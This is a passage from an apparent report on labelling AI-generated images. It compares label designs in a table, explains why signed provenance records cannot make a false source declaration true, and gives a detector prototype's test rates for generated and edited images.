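| Icon with a panel behind it | Wrong inferences, for those who open it; coarse filtering, if the record has fixed fields | Attention, because most people miss the icon or never open the panel |
| Text on the content itself | Attention, for some viewers | Wrong inferences, if the wording is vague |
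| Credited regions | Wrong inferences about which part AI made; filters that hide too much | Misdeclaration, even by honest creators |
| Labels scaled to risk | Attention to the most harmful content; wrong inferences about real events | Filtering for people who object to any AI |
| Evidence display | Wrong inferences about accuracy | Filtering by AI use |
| Human-made mark | Filtering for people who want no AI | Misdeclaration; no information about mixed work |

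A false declaration stays false in all of these designs, including signed records. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature can't show that a scene is real. If the flood writer entered "photograph by a local resident" as the source of her synthetic picture and her publisher signed the file, the signature would be valid even though the statement was false. C2PA therefore recommends separating what a device recorded from what a person typed, with labels such as "Entered by the creator".

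A fuller record gives a checker more evidence to compare, since a mismatch between a watermark and a signed history is a reason to investigate. LeeYouk's prototype compares each creator's declaration with the output of a detector. In tests on 400 images, the detector caught 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of partly edited ones, and it wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of real photographs. The detector checks only whether AI was involved, so if a creator described a wholly generated scene as a photograph with one object removed, its result would appear to confirm the declaration.
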